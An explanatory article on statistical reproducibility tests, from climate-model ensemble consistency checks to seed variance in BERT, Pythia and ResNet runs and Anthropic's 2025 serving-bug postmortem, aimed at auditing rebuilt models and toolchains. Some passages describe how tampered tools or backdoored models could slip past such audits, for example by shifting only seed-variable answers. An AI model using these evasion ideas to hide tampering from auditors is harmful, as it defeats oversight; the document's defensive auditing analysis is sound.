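Since at least the 1990s, climate scientists have had to decide whether runs with different bits still match. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice by solving physical equations, without any training. It gives the same bits every time on one machine with the same settings and number of processors. Changing the machine or compiler may change the rounding, and the resulting difference grows because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic. Within a few simulated hours, the difference is as large as the errors in the starting data of a real weather forecast, and the two runs soon have different weather.

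Different simulated weather is harmless as long as the climate, meaning the statistics of the weather, stays the same. In *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, Kennedy, Caldwell and colleagues therefore distinguish code changes that leave every bit the same, those that change the bits but not the climate, and those that change the climate. Comparing bits is enough to identify the first kind, but telling the second from the third is much harder.

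NCAR used to check a climate model on a new machine by simulating several hundred years, typically 400. Analysts compared the results with a run from a trusted machine, and a senior climate scientist decided whether to approve them. This took a lot of computing time, and the decision was subjective. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this process with a statistical test that needs three one-year runs from the new machine.

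### Scoring three new runs against 151 accepted ones

The test compares the new runs with an ensemble, a set of runs that the developers already accept:

1. On a trusted machine, the developers simulate one year 151 times. The runs differ only in random changes to the starting temperatures, of about a hundred-trillionth of a degree.
2. They average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the year and the globe. They then rescale each variable so that its mean over the 151 runs is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
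3. They use principal component analysis to turn the variables into new quantities, called components, that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. Each component is a weighted sum of all the variables. The developers keep 50 components and record the standard deviation of each.
4. Anyone who wants to test a new machine, compiler or piece of code makes three one-year runs with it and calculates their scores on the 50 components.
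5. A component fails if its score is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean in at least two of the three runs. The new version fails if at least three components do.

Principal components can reveal unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary on their own. Suppose that cloud cover and rainfall have a correlation of 0.9 across the ensemble, and that a new run has cloud cover 1.5 standard deviations below average and rainfall 1.5 above. Neither value is unusual alone. If x and y are the two variables rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the components are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and the second has a variance of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The new run's score on the second component has a magnitude of 3/√2 ≈ 2.1, which is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

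The false-alarm rate follows from the thresholds. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, derive it for components that follow a normal distribution. An honest run's score on one component is more than two standard deviations from the mean with probability r = 0.0455. The probability that this happens in at least two of three runs is

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

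With N components, the probability that at least three fail is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ − ½N(N − 1)p²(1 − p)ᴺ⁻²

For N = 50, this is about 0.35 percent. Baker and colleagues, who chose the thresholds by simulation, put the rate at 0.5 percent.

The developers chose a false-alarm rate, and the accepted runs determined how far each component could stray, so nobody had to decide how many degrees of warming or millimeters of rain would be acceptable. The less a variable changes between accepted runs, the tighter its tolerance.

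### What the test passed and failed

Baker and colleagues tried the test on changes that should not affect the climate, on changes that climate scientists expected to affect it, and on some whose effect nobody knew:

| Change | Failed components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five changes of compiler, compiler version or compiler settings | 0 to 2 | All passed |
| Ten altered physical parameters, such as dust emissions | 9 to 45 | All failed |
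| Horizontal diffusion reduced by a tenth | 1 | Passed |
| Six other combinations of machine and compiler | 0 or 1 | All passed |
| Three other machines: Mira, Bluewaters and Eos | 4 or 5 | All failed |
| Two older Intel compilers with aggressive optimization | 1 | Both passed |
| Intel's version 15 compiler with aggressive optimization | 38 | Failed |

The Intel result comes closest to auditing a toolchain. The same compiler passed at its normal optimization level and failed by a wide margin at a higher one, although nobody had edited the climate code. The test does not show where a problem lies, and finding it in about one and a half million lines of code would have taken a long time. Baker and colleagues avoided that compiler instead.

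The three machines that failed were borderline cases. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test seven more times on Mira and Bluewaters, some sets of runs passed and others failed. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) traced the failures on Mira to the fused multiply-add instruction, and Mira passed when it was disabled. Gensyn's RepOps library forbids the same instruction.

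An early version of the test had already exposed a bug on Mira. A new release of CESM failed decisively there and passed everywhere else. The code that generates random clouds contained an error that appeared only on big-endian machines, which store the most significant byte of each number first, and Mira was the only supported machine of that kind. Developers also installed a new version of the sea-ice code that they believed would leave the climate unchanged. It failed on every supported machine, with 19 or 20 failed components in the three examples that Baker and colleagues list. The investigation found several errors that separate tests of the sea-ice code had missed. Baker and colleagues also intend the test to reveal faulty hardware, but none of their examples involves a broken chip.

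Reducing the diffusion was the only change that was expected to fail but passed. It mainly affects small-scale features and extremes, such as heavy rain, and these largely disappear in an annual global average.

### Which runs belong in the accepted set

The 151 accepted runs all came from one compiler on one machine, so they differed only because of their starting temperatures. But honest users also change compilers, and Milroy and colleagues report that an ensemble with equal numbers of runs from three compilers classifies new versions more accurately. They recommend 300 or 453 runs in total.

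An auditor would need a reason to trust each tool used to produce the accepted runs. If one of the three compilers were faulty, its effects would count as normal variation, and later runs with the same fault would be more likely to pass. If every accepted run had come from the suspect Intel compiler, runs from sound compilers would probably have failed.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues stress that the test cannot show which of two differing versions is correct. They compared two NCAR machines, the newer of which used fused multiply-add by default. In theory this instruction makes results more accurate, because it rounds less often. Yet the newer machine failed 88 percent of tests with the instruction on and 0.1 percent with it off.

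### Stopping after nine time steps

CESM simulates a year in about 17,500 steps of 30 simulated minutes each. Milroy and colleagues found that nine steps, or four and a half simulated hours, are usually enough. By then the tiny temperature changes have spread to nearly all the variables, but the runs have not yet drifted so far apart that their differences would hide an error. The shorter simulation takes about a seventieth as much computing.

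The short test uses 350 accepted runs and 108 variables, each averaged over the globe at the ninth step. To choose the number of accepted runs, Milroy and colleagues made 801 runs, built ensembles of various sizes from them, and tested the remaining runs against each ensemble. They chose 350 because it was the smallest size that kept the typical false-alarm rate below 0.5 percent with little variation.

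They also measured how reliably the test detects a change. They made 30 runs of each altered version and tested all 4,060 possible groups of three. The failure rate is the share of these groups that fail the test. For the reduced diffusion, the one-year test had a failure rate of 33 percent, while the short test detected the change far more reliably. In another experiment, they made bare glacier ice absorb all sunlight, which affected 0.36 percent of the grid cells. The failure rate was 96.3 percent after nine steps but 12.8 percent for the one-year test, because feedbacks in the simulated climate had blurred the effect.

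The short test is so sensitive that it also fails versions with a different random number generator or time-stepping method, although neither should affect the long-term climate. Milroy and colleagues therefore recommend running the short test first and using the one-year test to investigate failures.

They also looked for changes that the short test would miss. None of those that climate scientists and software engineers suggested passed the short test and failed the long one, so Milroy and colleagues designed two:

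- They made all surfaces north of 57 degrees latitude absorb all sunlight. The simulation starts on January 1, when that region is almost completely dark, so the change has little effect in the first five hours. By summer the region has nearly constant daylight.
- They increased a coefficient for the drainage of water from the soil by a factor of 10,000. After nine steps, only deep layers of soil had changed. The effect took much longer to reach the atmosphere, where the test measures its variables.

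Even the one-year test detected these changes only some of the time. Ordinary mistakes seldom have such properties, but someone who knows when the test stops and what it measures can deliberately make changes that do. The two contrived examples are therefore more relevant to an auditor worried about sabotage than the many accidental changes the test detects.

### Extending the test to other climate programs

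Price-Broncucia and colleagues worked out a procedure for setting up the short test on other programs. They applied it to MPAS-A, another atmosphere simulator, and to a newer version of CESM with many more output variables:

| Program | Variables | Length of each run | Accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESM 1.3, one-year test | 120 | 1 year | 151 |
| CESM 1.3, short test | 108 | 9 steps | 350 |
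| MPAS-A | 43 | 12 steps | 200 |
| CESM 2.3 | 275 | 7 steps | 1,800 |

The newer CESM needs 130 components to capture 95 percent of the variation between runs. With that many, the two-standard-deviation limit would produce a false-alarm rate above 4 percent, so Price-Broncucia and colleagues widened the limit to 2.24.

They also needed many more runs because a small ensemble gives biased estimates, and the errors do not cancel out. With so few runs, principal component analysis tends to overestimate the spread of the components that vary most, so the test may miss real differences in them. It also tends to underestimate the spread of those that vary least, which leads to false alarms.

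An experiment by Price-Broncucia and colleagues shows how much an ensemble adds to a comparison of two single runs. MPAS-A sets a minimum viscosity in its top three layers of air, equal to 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 of a constant. They rewrote this code twice. The correct version gave the same minimums with slightly different rounding. The other had an off-by-one error, a common programming mistake, that set the minimums to 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

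They first compared each new version with the original in the usual way, by running both for 30 steps and calculating the typical difference in horizontal wind. It was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one. Chaos had made both versions diverge from the original almost equally, so this comparison could not reveal the bug. The correct version failed the ensemble test 0.22 percent of the time, and the faulty one failed it 100 percent of the time.

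The test checks whether a new run varies in the same ways as the accepted runs, rather than how far apart two runs are. Chaos moves the global averages in directions that the accepted runs also cover, but the bug moved them outside that range. NCAR now uses the test routinely. According to its *MPAS-Model-CI*, an automated system makes three runs and tests them whenever somebody changes the MPAS code.

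### Many variables, many chances of a false alarm

The US Department of Energy tests its climate model, E3SM, every night. The established test compares 30 accepted one-year runs with 30 new ones, all at low resolution to save time. For each of 120 variables, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the accepted and new versions were equivalent. A variable counts as different if its p-value is below 5 percent.

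Even when nothing has changed, about six of the 120 variables count as different on average. The number can be much higher on some nights because many of the variables are related. The developers therefore used a large set of accepted runs to measure how many differences occur by chance, and set the limit at 13.

Kelleher and Mahajan (2026), in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*, replace this limit with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and the new version fails if, for any i,

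p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 · i / m

With 120 variables, the new version fails if the smallest p-value is at most 0.0004, if the two smallest are at most 0.0008, or if the ten smallest are at most 0.004, and so on. A version can therefore fail because of one very clear difference or many moderate ones. The old rule did not account for the strength of the evidence, so a version with a few extreme differences could pass.

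The new rule reduced the average false-alarm rate from 4.6 to 3.2 percent in simulations that repeatedly drew two sets of runs from the same version. Kelleher and Mahajan also compared the rules on 53 nights when other tests had confirmed that the model still produced bit-for-bit identical output, so any failure was a false alarm. The old rule produced four false alarms and the new rule produced one, but 53 nights are too few for a precise estimate.

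They then measured the test's power by changing parameters by known amounts. When they changed a constant in the simulation of cloud turbulence by 1 percent, the test detected it only 3 to 4 percent of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. It detected a 5 percent change more than 90 percent of the time with the new rule, and a 10 percent change nearly always. The model is less sensitive to the parameter for drag from air flowing over mountains, which had to change by about 40 percent for similarly reliable detection.

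These measurements help developers interpret a pass, which could otherwise just mean that there were too few runs. Kelleher and Mahajan suggest that developers take a pass as a sign that their change probably has a smaller effect than a 5 percent change in the cloud constant. This is more informative than "no significant difference," but it applies only to effects that appear in the same global averages.

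The test has also exposed two changes to E3SM's chemistry code that the developers had expected to be harmless. One affected how clouds interact with airborne particles, and the other raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. Both altered the simulated climate, and the developers withdrew and reworked them.

### MLPerf: checking that a model does not learn too fast

AI hardware companies use a narrower version of the same idea. MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a target quality. MLCommons supplies a reference implementation of each benchmark, but companies may write their own.

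MLPerf participants can't all run the same code, as Mattson (2020) explained in a conference talk. A larger system processes larger batches of examples and so needs different training settings. The number of steps to the target also varies between runs, so MLCommons requires several runs. In an earlier round, the minimum was three for a large language model, ten for speech recognition and 40 for a medical imaging task, according to Dell Technologies. MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*. Even so, the results remain uncertain by roughly 2.5 percent for imaging benchmarks and 5 percent for the others.

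A company that reimplements a model could cheat by changing the training method so that the model needs fewer passes through the data, known as epochs. This would give it a better time without faster hardware. To prevent this, MLCommons uses reference convergence points, which record how many epochs the reference implementation needs with particular settings. To set these points for a new reference, MLCommons wants about 10 to 100 runs with different seeds, all of which must reach the target in a similar number of steps.

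Suppose that the reference needs 10 epochs on average, and that three companies have systems that take 5 minutes per epoch. If MLCommons scales the times in proportion to the epochs, the results are as follows:

| Company | Epochs needed | Measured time | Time after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| B | 10 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| C | 12 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

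MLCommons adjusts Company A's result to the expected number of epochs, so the company gains nothing from learning in fewer. Company C's time remains unchanged. Dell describes the reference as a lower bound on the number of epochs, so the check catches only runs that take too few epochs, whereas an equivalence test would also catch runs that take too many. This makes sense for a speed competition, since a company whose software learns too slowly already gets a worse time and has a reason to fix it.

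The check is a weak test of a toolchain. A faulty kernel at Company C could corrupt some gradients, and the only sign would be a slower time than expected. The check would miss any change that leaves the number of epochs the same. AMD describes a recent benchmark, based on an 8-billion-weight language model, in which each evaluation uses the same 1,024 passages, about 8.4 million tokens. Training counts as successful once the model predicts those passages well enough, regardless of how it does on other text.

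### What this would take for a rebuilt model

Kelleher and Mahajan suggest that similar tests could assess AI-based climate models. The method could also work for other trained models. An auditor would train a set of models with trusted tools, measure their losses and scores on many kinds of text, and check whether a rebuild's results fall within their range. Chang and colleagues' 1 percent rule would have rejected their own rerun. They could have used this method to set a realistic tolerance.

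The main obstacle is the number of runs. Training Open-1B took about a month, so 151 runs on the same cluster would take more than 12 years. The climate test only requires more runs than variables, so testing fewer variables would take fewer runs. But the published sets of repeated language-model runs are much smaller than the climate ensembles.

Auditors could also stop runs early, starting each from the same checkpoint with tiny changes to the weights and training for only 100 steps. At Open-1B's average speed, 200 such runs would take about a week. Three more runs with the toolchain under test could then show whether that toolchain shifts the results beyond their normal range. Like the nine-step climate test, this would miss faults that take longer to appear. The bug in ByteDance's embedding kernel, for example, first corrupted the model at step 3,080. An auditor would therefore have to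 start from several checkpoints and might still miss the rare tokens that triggered the bug.

Testing more variables would help detect more kinds of change, but it would also require more accepted runs. When NCAR's researchers developed a test for the ocean, they found that global averages hid the effects of some changes, so they compared individual locations instead. A language model's average loss can hide changes in the same way.

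No list of variables can cover the model's response to every possible input. A model with a backdoor can fall well within the accepted range if the auditor's texts do not contain the trigger. Training more reference models would let the auditor measure that range more precisely but would not help find the trigger.

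## MultiBERTs and PolyPythias: same recipe, different random seeds

Several research groups have trained the same language model many times, changing only the random seed. The differences between the finished models show how much honest rebuilds can vary, and a tester who demands closer agreement will reject honest rebuilds. Roughly the same limit applies to rebuilds that reuse the original's seed on ordinary software, because rounding there has about as much effect as a new seed.

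### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learns to fill in words hidden from ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Users then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on examples of one task. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained 25 copies that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the text. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips. They fine-tuned every copy five times on each of eight language tasks and compared the answers one by one:

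| Task | Agreement, same pretraining run | Agreement, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Judging whether a text answers a question | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same, on a small dataset (RTE) | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| The same, on trick sentences (HANS) | 88.3% | 81.9% |

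Models from different pretraining runs agreed on more than 90 percent of answers for most tasks. The main exception was RTE, where the models answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The table also shows that expected agreement depends on how much of the training is repeated. A tester who expected the 93.6 percent agreement on MNLI that comes from repeating fine-tuning alone would wrongly suspect an honest rebuild that repeated the pretraining too.

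Some measures of bias varied much more than accuracy. Sellam and colleagues used BERT in a program that decides whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the program's tendency to link an occupation with women or men and the real share of women in that occupation. Across the pretraining seeds, accuracy was 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

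Part of that range came from training the pronoun program, which has its own seed. To check how much, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 such programs on each of several BERT copies. The average correlation was 0.37 for one copy and 0.57 for another, a difference too large for the program's seed or the choice of occupations to explain. The pretraining seed had therefore made one copy more biased than the other.

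They also tested a deliberate change by training each of the 25 copies for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she." The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy fell only from 62.6 to 62.3 percent. After the change, the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the earlier range. Someone comparing one changed model with one unchanged model from another seed could have missed the effect or even seen the opposite. Sellam and colleagues detected it because they had 25 pairs and compared each copy with its own modified version.

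### An original that did not fit among its copies

With the 25 copies, Sellam and colleagues also tried to rebuild a released model, Google's original BERT. They followed its code and procedure, with a few small changes to the settings. The exact training text was not available, so they used a newer collection that other researchers had assembled in the same way.

On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the 25 copies. But it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text. If the original had been a 26th run of the same procedure, it would have come first or last on any given test about one time in 13.

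Changing the length of training did not remove the mismatch. After one million steps, the number reported for the original, the copies matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on the other tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on the other tasks but beat it on the newer version of SQuAD by 1.9 to 2.9 points. Sellam and colleagues suggest that both randomness and differences in setup may be responsible. With only one original, they could not separate the two. An auditor in their position would also have to consider whether a tool had been altered.

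### Equal test scores, different rules

The trick sentences in the table come from HANS, a dataset that exposes shortcuts. A model might, for example, label one sentence as following from another whenever both use the same words. That rule often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard MNLI test, but their accuracy on HANS sentences that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

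The models may have learned different rules that give the same answer to most ordinary questions. Later research by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the models that handled such sentences well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, so gradually moving the weights from one group to the other would produce worse models along the way.

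D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. Those models may still behave differently on other data, and the seed can determine which one the developer gets.

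They distinguish underspecification from flaws in the training data. In one study they cite, a skin lesion classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks help any model classify the training photographs, so reruns should share the defect. A defect caused by underspecification varies from run to run. If an auditor finds a defect in every run with one toolchain and in no run with another, chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

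D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, each with a different random seed. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Yet two of these models gave different answers for 16 percent of the images, on average. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large, and a model's accuracy on the standard test did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

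On ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two models disagreed on 51 percent of the images. Accuracy was only 26 percent, and models that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that accuracy differed between models by more than it would if the errors had fallen randomly among them. This was true on ObjectNet but not on ImageNet, so some seeds had produced models that were better at recognizing the unusual images.

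The same happened with a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, fine-tuned with different seeds, varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from a similar test on skin photographs was weaker. Accuracy varied within groups of patients with the same skin type, but only one skin type showed clearly more variation than small samples would produce.

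This variation remains after safety training. Chang and colleagues found that models trained the same way can differ in which harmful requests they refuse, even when the runs use the same seed.

### Fifty Pythia runs and two outliers

BERT fills in missing words, whereas most current language models predict the next one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied seeds in next-word models. It added 45 runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps.

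Most results were stable. Models of one size reached similar accuracy whatever the seed, and they learned in the same phases at about the same steps. Their individual answers agreed less well. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, pₑ is 25 percent, so a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5 percent of the time.

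Agreement between seeds had been higher, at about 0.7, after 1,000 steps. The models still performed poorly then, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all tended to give the same wrong answers. Two models can therefore agree closely because neither has learned much.

Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, were outliers. Their loss jumped during training, and they scored unusually badly on the final tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used them to sort the checkpoints into five states. The 48 normal runs passed through these states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their scores fell, and later returned to earlier states.

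At this size, two out of ten seeds had sudden jumps in the loss without any known hardware fault. Faulty chips can also cause such jumps, so an auditor who saw one might suspect the hardware. Repeating the run with the same seed, on trusted machines and deterministic software, would help to identify the cause, because the jump should recur if the seed caused it but not if a faulty chip did.

The outliers also make it harder to set a tolerance. Including them makes the permitted range of scores much wider, but if they are excluded, a rebuild that follows the recipe will fail when its seed happens to produce an outlier.

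Few developers have the budget for enough runs to find out how common such outliers are in larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of their limited computing budget. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released models with up to 12 billion weights, but only one run of each. Single runs are still common. For example, *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, uses one seed for each configuration and cites the cost of repeated runs.

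Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times takes less compute than repeating the pretraining with different seeds, but it does not replace those runs, because models that share a pretraining run also share its peculiarities. For this reason, Knopov and Shvai treat the MultiBERTs as 25 independent runs, even though fine-tuning each one five times would give 125 models.

### Equal accuracy after different training histories

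The order of the training data can also leave lasting effects. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

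Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97 percent accuracy and their scores were within 0.2 points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 steps of the shared training. The matched networks still gave different answers for 3.06 percent of the images.

That is a large share for such accurate models. After 10,000 steps, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.4 and 1.5 percent. If two networks with those error rates never got the same image wrong, they would disagree on 2.9 percent of images, the sum of the two rates. The actual figure was 2.7 percent, which suggests that they shared few mistakes.

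The networks also differed internally. Mutlu compared the patterns of activity in two layers, using a score that is 0 when the patterns are the same apart from simple transformations. The matched pairs averaged 0.14. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.19 after 50,000 shared steps, so the traces of the earlier order had not faded. These were small networks on an easy task, and reversing the order is a much bigger change than using a new seed. But the result shows that a tool could change the order of the training data without the change showing in the final accuracy.

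Two models that match today may also react differently to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, proposes calling two checkpoints equivalent if they respond alike when somebody disturbs the training and lets it continue. Truong tested a one-layer network learning to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. He tripled weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps, and compared the test loss after 500 steps with that of an undisturbed continuation.

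When Truong repeated this from the same checkpoint with different batches, the response varied much less than it did between checkpoints, so each checkpoint had a characteristic response. Truong then tried to use the loss and the size of the weights to predict which checkpoints from independent runs would respond alike. Adding 15 statistics of the weights, activations and gradients seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 percent, but when Truong shuffled these statistics between runs, 30 percent of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

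None of these measurements could therefore show that two checkpoints from different runs were equivalent in this sense. The evidence comes from one tiny model and one kind of disturbance. If the result holds more widely, it matters to developers who build on a released model, because a rebuild that matches the original could still diverge from it after the same fine-tuning.

### What a matching benchmark score can establish

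Suppose that an original and its rebuild each answer 1,000 questions and get about 80 percent right. If the tester knows only the two totals, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

At the usual 5 percent level, a measured gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points. A true gap of 3.5 points would pass that threshold only about half the time. The true gap has to be about 5 points for the test to detect it with 80 percent probability.

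A tester who has the individual answers can do better, because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 60 of these, or 6 percent, the standard error is

√60 / 1,000 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The threshold for significance falls to about 1.5 points, and the gap the tester can detect with 80 percent probability falls to about 2.2 points. For example, if the original is right on 38 of the 60 questions and the rebuild on 22, the gap of 1.6 points is barely significant.

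If the 60 questions split evenly, the scores are equal:

| | Rebuild right | Rebuild wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 770 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 170 |

Both models score exactly 80 percent, although 30 answers have become wrong and 30 others have become right. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of the 170 questions that both missed. No accuracy score, paired or unpaired, would show those differences.

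These calculations account only for chance in which questions are on the test. They can show that two models differ, but two correct runs of the same recipe with different seeds also differ, and a long enough test will detect that difference. To attribute a difference to the toolchain, the tester has to know how much scores vary between seeds.

A longer test reduces the variation in scores between training runs in some cases but not in others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of questions was only 0.21, so most of the variation came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model, the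 figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some runs produced models that were really worse, and more questions would hardly have reduced the variation.

### Changes that stand out from seed noise

If a measurement has standard deviation s between honest runs, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation s√2. Only a gap larger than about 2.8s is then unusual at the 5 percent level. The experiments above give the following rough limits, assuming that the results follow a normal distribution. The figure for the loss comes from an experiment with only four seeds that *SPICE* cites:

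| Measurement | Standard deviation between runs | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet | 0.11 points | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated images | 2.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Smaller BERT, errors on paraphrases | 0.80 points | 2.2 points |
| Larger BERT, errors on paraphrases | 2.24 points | 6.2 points |
| Language model with 134 million weights, loss | 0.011 | 0.03 |
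| BERT, bias correlation | 0.11 | 0.3 |

If a faulty library lowered accuracy by one point, the drop would be obvious in the first case and undetectable in the fourth. A rule such as "scores must match within one percent" would therefore be far too loose for one test and too strict for another.

Comparing models answer by answer can reveal changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. Two untampered ResNet-50 models disagree on 16.0 percent of ImageNet images, and this rate varies by only about 0.1 points. If an altered tool replaced 1 percent of the rebuild's answers at random, disagreement would rise to about 16.8 percent, far outside the normal range. It would probably still rise noticeably if the tool corrected as many mistakes as it introduced, leaving accuracy unchanged.

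An attacker could avoid this by changing only answers that already vary between seeds, and there may be many of them. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, the 100 models were either all right or all wrong on 72 percent of the MNLI questions. On the other 28 percent, the models differed even without tampering.

A tester can learn more from the 6,526 of 9,815 questions that all 100 models answered correctly. Among 101 honest runs, each is equally likely to be the only one that misses a given question, so a new honest run should miss at most about 28 of the 6,526 on average, and probably far fewer. A rebuild that missed 100 of them would be suspicious even if its total score were normal. But this test needs many reference runs, and the figures apply only to fine-tuning the same pretrained model.

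Shifts in one direction on a particular subject are harder to judge. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions comparing a company's products with those of its competitors, and honest runs disagree on 100 of them. If each disagreement were as likely to favor the company as its competitors, the net shift would have a standard deviation of 10 answers. An altered tool that moved 40 answers in the company's favor would then be easy to detect.

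But disagreements between seeds are not independent in this way, because a seed can shift a whole group of answers together, as it did with the bias correlations and the swapped subjects and objects. A consistent tilt in a single rebuild may therefore be due to chance in training, so the tester has to measure the same tilt in several accepted runs, much as climate scientists do with their simulated variables.

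The pronoun experiment by Sellam and colleagues shows roughly how many runs this takes. Their change to the training text lowered the bias correlation by 0.16, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.11. A tester who compared one run from each procedure would detect a shift of that size only about 18 percent of the time, even if they already knew the standard deviation. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about eight runs of each procedure, which usually costs too much for a large language model. Seed noise disappears only when the two models should have identical weights, as with two served copies of one model, and a tester can then look for much smaller differences.

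## Served copies of one model: comparing output distributions

Most people use language models through a service that runs the model on the provider's computers. Every server for a given model should hold identical weights, so any differences in output should come from the serving software and hardware, such as compilers, kernels and chips.

### A compiler fault in Claude

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, users reported that answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the reports to three bugs that overlapped in time:

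- A routing mistake sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A fault in XLA, the compiler for the TPUs, sometimes returned the wrong candidates for the next token. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models.

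The compiler fault affected the last step of generating a token. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic draws only from the most likely tokens, whose probabilities typically add up to 99 or 99.9 percent. Finding these tokens exactly used to be slow, so the servers used a faster approximation that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled program returned completely wrong results and could exclude the most likely token.

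In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found a cause. The compiler had converted some 16-bit operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could select different tokens as the most likely. In late August 2025, the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximation for some time.

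The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result also depended on whether debugging tools were on. But according to Anthropic, once the engineers had isolated the faulty operation, the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. A second toolchain could therefore serve as a reference, as in diverse double-compiling.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the decline that users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Comparing weights would not have revealed the fault either, because it did not change them. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which made the servers slightly less efficient, and developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably.

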